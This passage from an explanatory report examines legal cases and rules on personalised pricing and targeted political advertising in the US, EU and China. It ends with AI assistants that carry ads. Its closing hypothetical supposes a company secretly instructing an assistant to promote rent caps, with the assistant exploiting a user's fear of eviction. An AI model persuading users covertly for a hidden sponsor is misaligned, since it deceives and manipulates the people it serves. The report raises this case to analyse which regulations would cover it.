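Reuters reported on 17 December that the FTC was also investigating the pricing software. The New York attorney general wrote to Instacart in January 2026, and the House committee did so in March, but neither the FTC nor New York has announced a penalty over the tests. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that the FTC was launching a surveillance-pricing investigation in October 2026, while DoorDash, another delivery company, was planning to buy Instacart for about $17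 billion.

### The cases so far

| Case | Who paid more | Legal basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder, California | Subscribers aged 30 and over | Civil-rights law | Settlement of about $60 million |
| Tinder, European Union | Mainly older users | Unfair-practices law | Promise to tell users |
| Ctrip, China | One hotel guest | Consumer-fraud law | The guest won |
| Instacart, New York | Shoppers picked at random, according to Instacart | Disclosure law | No announced result |
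| California inquiry | Not public | Privacy law | No announced result |
| JetBlue | Individual travellers, allegedly | Alleged secret tracking | Pending |
| Washington Post | Individual subscribers, allegedly | Alleged failure to disclose | Pending |
| Delta | Individual travellers, allegedly | Alleged breach of its privacy policy | Pending |

The dating app Tinder charged Californians under 30 about $10 a month for its premium service and older users up to $20. Allan Candelore, an older subscriber, sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate arbitrarily. Tinder argued that younger people have less money. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court let the case continue. It held that a company can't charge someone more because of a generalisation about their age group, even if the generalisation is true on average. Defenders of individual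 prices object to student discounts for the same reason. Tinder's owner, Match Group, agreed to settle in 2025.

National consumer authorities in Europe, led by those of Sweden and the Netherlands, concluded that Tinder was personalising prices without telling users, and considered this unfair. Tinder had offered younger people lower prices and given discounts to some people who hadn't subscribed at the standard rate. The European Commission announced in March 2024 that Tinder had promised not to set prices by age without saying so beforehand, and to tell people when software had personalised a discount and why. Tinder could continue both practices if it disclosed them.

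In China's best-known ruling on personalised pricing, a customer surnamed Hu sued the travel platform Ctrip, where she was a high-tier member. She had booked a hotel room through its app for 2,889 yuan, then learned at the hotel that the room cost about 1,378. She accused Ctrip of using her data to overcharge a loyal customer. In 2021 a court in Shaoxing awarded her nearly 4,800 yuan, including three times the overcharge, under the consumer law on fraud. The court found fraud because Ctrip had promised members a discount and then shown her a false price, so she didn't need to prove that an algorithm had used her data.

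Another customer sued the delivery platform Meituan after paying one yuan more for delivery than a second account paid for the same meal from the same restaurant. Courts in Changsha rejected his claim because the two orders were placed at different times and the fee changed with demand, so his evidence couldn't rule out dynamic pricing.

The American inquiries are at an earlier stage. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, he relies on a rule in the state's privacy act that lets businesses use personal information only for purposes consumers would reasonably expect. A shopper may expect a site to use her browsing to recommend products but not to set her price. The rule has no threshold for group size, so it could cover a surcharge on 40,000 people as well as a surcharge on one.

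The New York attorney general's letter to Instacart relies on the state's label law. MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing* quotes the office's view that a notice on a separate web page, with nothing beside the prices, was not "clear and conspicuous". Godoy (2026), in *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*, reports that the office also asked how Instacart chose customers for its experiments. If Instacart did choose them at random, the item prices probably needed no label. Instacart says it complied fully.

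Private plaintiffs make the most direct claims about individual prices. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses JetBlue of Using Customers' Personal Data to Raise Air Fares* (2026) describes a complaint that JetBlue uses hidden trackers to set fares. The plaintiff says that tickets "should cost the same for each similarly seated passenger", which would also rule out ordinary dynamic pricing. JetBlue denies using personal information to set individual fares, and as of June 2026 no court had certified a class, according to Open Class Actions' *JetBlue Surveillance Pricing Class Action Lawsuit (2026)* (2026). In December 2026, eight travellers sued Delta and two of its technology suppliers, Sabre and Fetcherr. Novak's *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports their claim that Delta promises "the lowest applicable published fare" in its privacy policy. Delta says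 it has "zero tolerance for discriminatory or predatory pricing".

Washington Post subscribers have better evidence because the newspaper supplied it. In March 2026 some got emails announcing higher prices, with a notice at the bottom, required by New York law, that an algorithm had used their personal data. Stoll Berne's *Washington Post Faces Lawsuit Over Personalized Subscription Pricing* reports that the plaintiffs allege the practice began as early as December 2024. The law doesn't let customers sue, but the notice told them their data had been used, which is the hardest fact for outsiders to establish. They still have to show how the data affected their prices, and the notice would read the same if 50,000 readers had been given the same price.

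### Who has to prove it

No concluded case has established that a company set an individual price for someone based on data about them. Tinder set its prices by group, and the Ctrip ruling was based on a broken promise. In the three pending class actions, the plaintiffs allege individual pricing, but no court has yet tested their evidence. The lack of proven cases may be because individual prices are rare, or because the customers who pay them seldom find out.

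In almost all of these cases, the person or agency complaining has to prove the claim. Candelore could do so easily because his age group's price wasn't secret, and Hu had the hotel's own price for comparison. A customer charged a secret individual price has no such evidence. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that many antitrust claims over algorithmic pricing have failed because plaintiffs couldn't prove that companies had shared consumers' pricing data.

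New York's label law makes the state's task somewhat easier. Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* explains that the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed, only that a seller used personal data without the label. But she must first send a letter giving the seller time to comply, so a company could personalise prices secretly until the letter came, then add the label and owe nothing under that law. Article 69 of China's Personal Information Protection Law goes further by making a company liable for harm caused by its handling of personal information unless it proves that it was not at fault. A customer must still link the harm to the company's handling of her data, and the claim against Meituan would probably have failed on that point anyway.

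Random price tests make it harder to prove that a seller is personalising prices. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, notes that the California bill exempted random price variations, so a seller accused of personalising could answer, as Instacart did, that its prices were set at random. Outsiders can't easily disprove that, but a seller that did run a random test can prove it with its records of who was in which group. A law could require sellers to keep those records and produce them when a regulator finds customers paying different prices at the same time.

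## How rules on advertising and political persuasion draw the line

European law on political advertising restricts targeting according to where a campaign got its data and whether the voter agreed to their use, whereas most of the new pricing laws focus on whether the rule behind a price is public. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to "a specific person or group of persons", so the same conditions apply whether the audience is one person or a million.

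### What the EU lets a campaign do

An advertiser may use personal data to target an online political advertisement only if:

1. whoever controls the data collected them from the person concerned
2. that person explicitly agreed to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
3. the targeting involves no profiling with sensitive data, such as data on political opinions, religion, health or ethnic origin.

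If a tenant says on a party's website form that she rents, and agrees to political advertising based on her answers, the party may show her an advertisement that nobody else sees. But it may not show the same advertisement to 500,000 people whom a platform has classified as left-wing, even if they all consent. A ban on individual targeting would do nearly the opposite, prohibiting the first advertisement and allowing the second.

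An explanatory note extends the rule on sensitive data to inferred traits. A company that sorts people by political belief breaks the rule even if it starts from harmless data, guesses wrong or gives the category another name. The rule could apply widely, because a model that predicts who will respond to a Green Party advertisement comes close to predicting who supports the party.

The same conditions apply to "ad-delivery techniques", the software a platform uses to show an advertisement to the people most likely to respond. Another note suggests that platforms should let advertisers combine no more than five categories of data. That would be weak protection if each interest counted as a category, since four rare interests were usually enough to single out a Facebook user.

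A party can email its members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, provided it doesn't use data to select who gets which message. The conditions apply only online, so a campaign could have a language model write 5,000 different letters and send them by post, although general data-protection law would still apply.

### What happened when the rules took effect

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped selling political advertising in the EU. Google's reasons, given in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024), were that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply at scale, that no reliable data covered every local election in 27 countries, and that guidance might come too late. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected more directly to the limits on targeting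 and delivery, saying they would leave people with less relevant advertisements.

Smaller firms left too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, held a public discussion in March 2026 while drafting guidelines. According to its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), companies said they had no ready-made tools for collecting separate consent. They were unsure whether they could use an IP address, which shows roughly where an internet connection is, to limit an advertisement to one town, and they struggled to tell permitted personalisation from prohibited profiling. Several said the easiest way to comply was to avoid the rules altogether.

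Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, thinks the EU should have regulated transparency and left targeting to existing privacy law. It argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) that the platforms' exit from political advertising hurt centrist parties most. Political actors in Germany spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. Before Saxony-Anhalt's state election in September 2026, every party's spending was effectively zero.

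These figures show which parties lost a tool, but not how many votes they lost as a result. *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026), a German report on the same round of elections, found that campaigns seemed more varied without advertisements, but that social media algorithms that reward populism had become more important. Google would probably have stopped running political advertisements even without the targeting rules, since a law that only required labels would still have needed a definition of political advertising and a list of elections.

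The platforms enforce their own bans unevenly. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, one Facebook page ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos. According to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), Meta removed individual advertisements, but the page's operators kept reposting the same videos, in 96% of cases by the next day. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements monitors reported. In September, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found the same problem in Ireland.

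The regulation also provides for a public archive, which could expose a candidate who makes contradictory promises to tenants and landlords. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a voluntary pilot opened on 12 October 2026. It will record who paid for each advertisement and whether the advertiser used personal data or AI to target it. It will probably have few advertisements to record, because Google and Meta no longer carry political advertising in the EU.

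### Sensitive data, children and manipulation

The EU's Digital Services Act covers all advertising on online platforms. Article 26 bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, and Article 28 bars them from profiling users for advertising when they are reasonably certain that the users are minors. These bans depend on the type of data and the viewer's age, and they apply even if the viewer consents or the audience is large. In 2024, after questions from the European Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target Europeans by their membership of LinkedIn groups, some of which are very large.

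The EU's AI Act adds a test of harm. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The wording, as quoted by Inside Privacy, covers "a person or a group of persons". The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, subject to the same test of harm.

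The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accept that personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. One of their examples of a forbidden practice is a system that aims advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in poor postcodes, which is group targeting. The Commission's approach is close to the purpose-based proposal discussed earlier, but it has a higher threshold of significant harm. A $60 surcharge on a washing machine might not meet that threshold, and it is unclear whether manipulating someone into voting differently would.

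The Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the Act's provisions on manipulative design, personalised pricing and AI agents but thinks it leaves too much of the work to users. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on the proposal yet.

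### Limits that platforms set themselves

LinkedIn requires an audience of at least 300 members, and Facebook requires an advertiser's uploaded customer list to match at least 100 users. Unless such a minimum applies to the final audience, an advertiser can still target one person. For example, an advertiser could upload a list of one man and 99 women and then show the advertisement only to men. The Facebook campaigns that reached a single person used interests instead of a list, so a minimum for lists would not have stopped them.

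In late 2019 Google announced that election advertisers could choose audiences only by age, gender and location down to the postal code, or by the content of the page where the advertisement appeared. They could no longer upload lists of voters or use Google's guesses about who leaned left or right. An American postal code covers about 10,000 people on average, and Google sorts adults into six age brackets, so the narrowest audience by age, gender and postal code would average about 650 adults. The broad age brackets matter because estimates from census data suggest that gender, postal code and a full date of birth single out between 63% and 87% of Americans.

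Limits like these restrict the audience an advertiser can choose, but the platform's algorithm still decides who within that audience sees the advertisement. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought political advertisements on Facebook to measure the algorithm's influence. Facebook tended to show an advertisement to people whose politics it predicted would match the advertisement's, and charged more to reach everyone else. The effect was strongest for small budgets. They concluded that restricting advertisers' targeting tools would not be enough to ensure that political advertisements reach people with diverse views.

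In more than 80,000 advertisements from Germany's 2021 election, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2024) also found large differences between the audiences parties targeted and those they reached. Populist parties reached more people per euro than other parties, so the AfD's small share of spending in 2025 may understate what it lost when the platforms stopped running political advertisements.

Google's limits therefore stopped campaigns, but not software, from picking out individuals. They still made advertisements easier to rebut, because everyone who saw an advertisement saw the same one.

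### Free speech in the United States

Google could set these limits because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. A US law with the same limits would restrict political speech based on its content. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Speaking to one voter at a time gets no less protection than speaking to a crowd. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court described petition circulators' conversations with voters as "core political speech".

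The Court has also struck down a law against using personal data to tailor sales pitches. Drug companies bought pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed, so their sales staff could adapt their pitch to that doctor. Vermont banned this unless the doctor consented. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court ruled 6–3 against Vermont, partly because the state let others use the same records for other purposes. Political messages generally get more protection than sales pitches.

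A government defending a ban would also have to show that individually targeted messages do serious harm, but experiments so far suggest that tailoring makes messages only slightly more persuasive. It would then have to explain why a public archive would not be enough.

A ban on personalised prices largely avoids these problems. In the New York credit-card case, the Supreme Court contrasted the surcharge law with an ordinary price regulation, which limits what a shop may collect and affects speech only incidentally. A shop that must charge everyone $4 for eggs can still say whatever it likes about them. Sellers could cite *Sorrell* against a rule on using personal data, but Vermont was trying to weaken a message, while a pricing law is meant to change what people pay.

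Members of Congress have tried to restrict targeting anyway:

- The **Banning Microtargeted Political Ads Act**, which Anna Eshoo introduced in 2020, would have allowed political targeting by broad areas such as states, cities and congressional districts, or with the recipient's consent.
- The **Protecting Democracy from Disinformation Act**, which David Cicilline introduced in the same year, would have limited political targeting to age, gender and location, much as Google had.
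- The **Banning Surveillance Advertising Act** of 2022 would have covered all advertising and allowed targeting by broad location or by the content of a page.

None of the bills became law. The 2022 bill might have had a better chance in court because it didn't single out political speech, though *Sorrell* would still have been an obstacle.

Rules based on consent have fared better. US law requires consent before anyone, including a political campaign, calls a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an exception for collecting government debts but left the consent requirement in force. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A campaign therefore needs a voter's consent before it uses an AI voice to call her mobile phone with a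 message composed for her.

### Replies composed for one user

Companies have begun to sell ads inside AI assistants. When OpenAI started testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said it would keep ads separate from answers and choose them based on the conversation and, with the user's permission, past chats. It also said it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as politics and health, or to users it believed to be under 18. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* that Google is bringing ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to ten more markets. Anthropic promised in February to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

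These advertisements resemble the lookalike audience. The answers are harder to regulate because the assistant writes each one for a single user.

AI companies restrict campaigning through their terms of use. OpenAI used to ban campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", which covered groups as well as individuals. Its October 2025 policy bans political campaigning and lobbying altogether. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign content with a narrower one on deceptive uses and voter targeting, so a volunteer could ask Claude to draft a leaflet for the whole town. A campaign that runs an open-weights model on its own computers can ignore both companies' terms.

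Some laws require a campaign to disclose that it is using AI. Since 2019, California has banned people from passing off a bot as a human in order to sell something or influence a vote. Disclosure may discourage campaigns from using AI, because people may respond badly to it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of campaign contacts. In both countries, people found contact from a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact from a human, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. They might react differently to a real conversation.

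The table shows which rules would probably reach a chatbot's reply to one user:

| Rule | Test | Does it reach the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | Source of data, consent, no sensitive profiling | Yes, if a campaign or a paying sponsor is behind it |
| Digital Services Act limits on advertising | Sensitive data, age | Probably not, because they cover platforms that publish users' content |
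| AI Act bans | Manipulation or exploited vulnerability, plus significant harm | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| Google's 2019 limits | Data the advertiser selects | No |
| Minimum audience sizes | Group size | No, because they apply only to advertising audiences |
| US law on automated calls | Consent | Only if an artificial voice delivers it by phone |
| California's bot law | Deception | Only if the bot hides what it is |
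| AI companies' terms | Political purpose or voter targeting | Yes, for customers who build on their models |

An assistant with no sponsor mostly falls outside these rules. Suppose the tenant asks an assistant whether rent caps work and mentions that she fears eviction, and the assistant builds its argument around that fear. If nobody paid for the reply or designed the assistant to influence a vote, the EU's political advertising rules probably don't apply, and the AI Act would require proof of significant harm. If the company had secretly told the assistant to promote rent caps, the advertising rules probably would apply, because their definition of political advertising includes "in-house activities". The company would then need the tenant's explicit consent to use what she had said, and could not use a guess about her politics to choose an argument. But a regulator could not tell from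 that conversation alone whether the company had given the assistant such an instruction.
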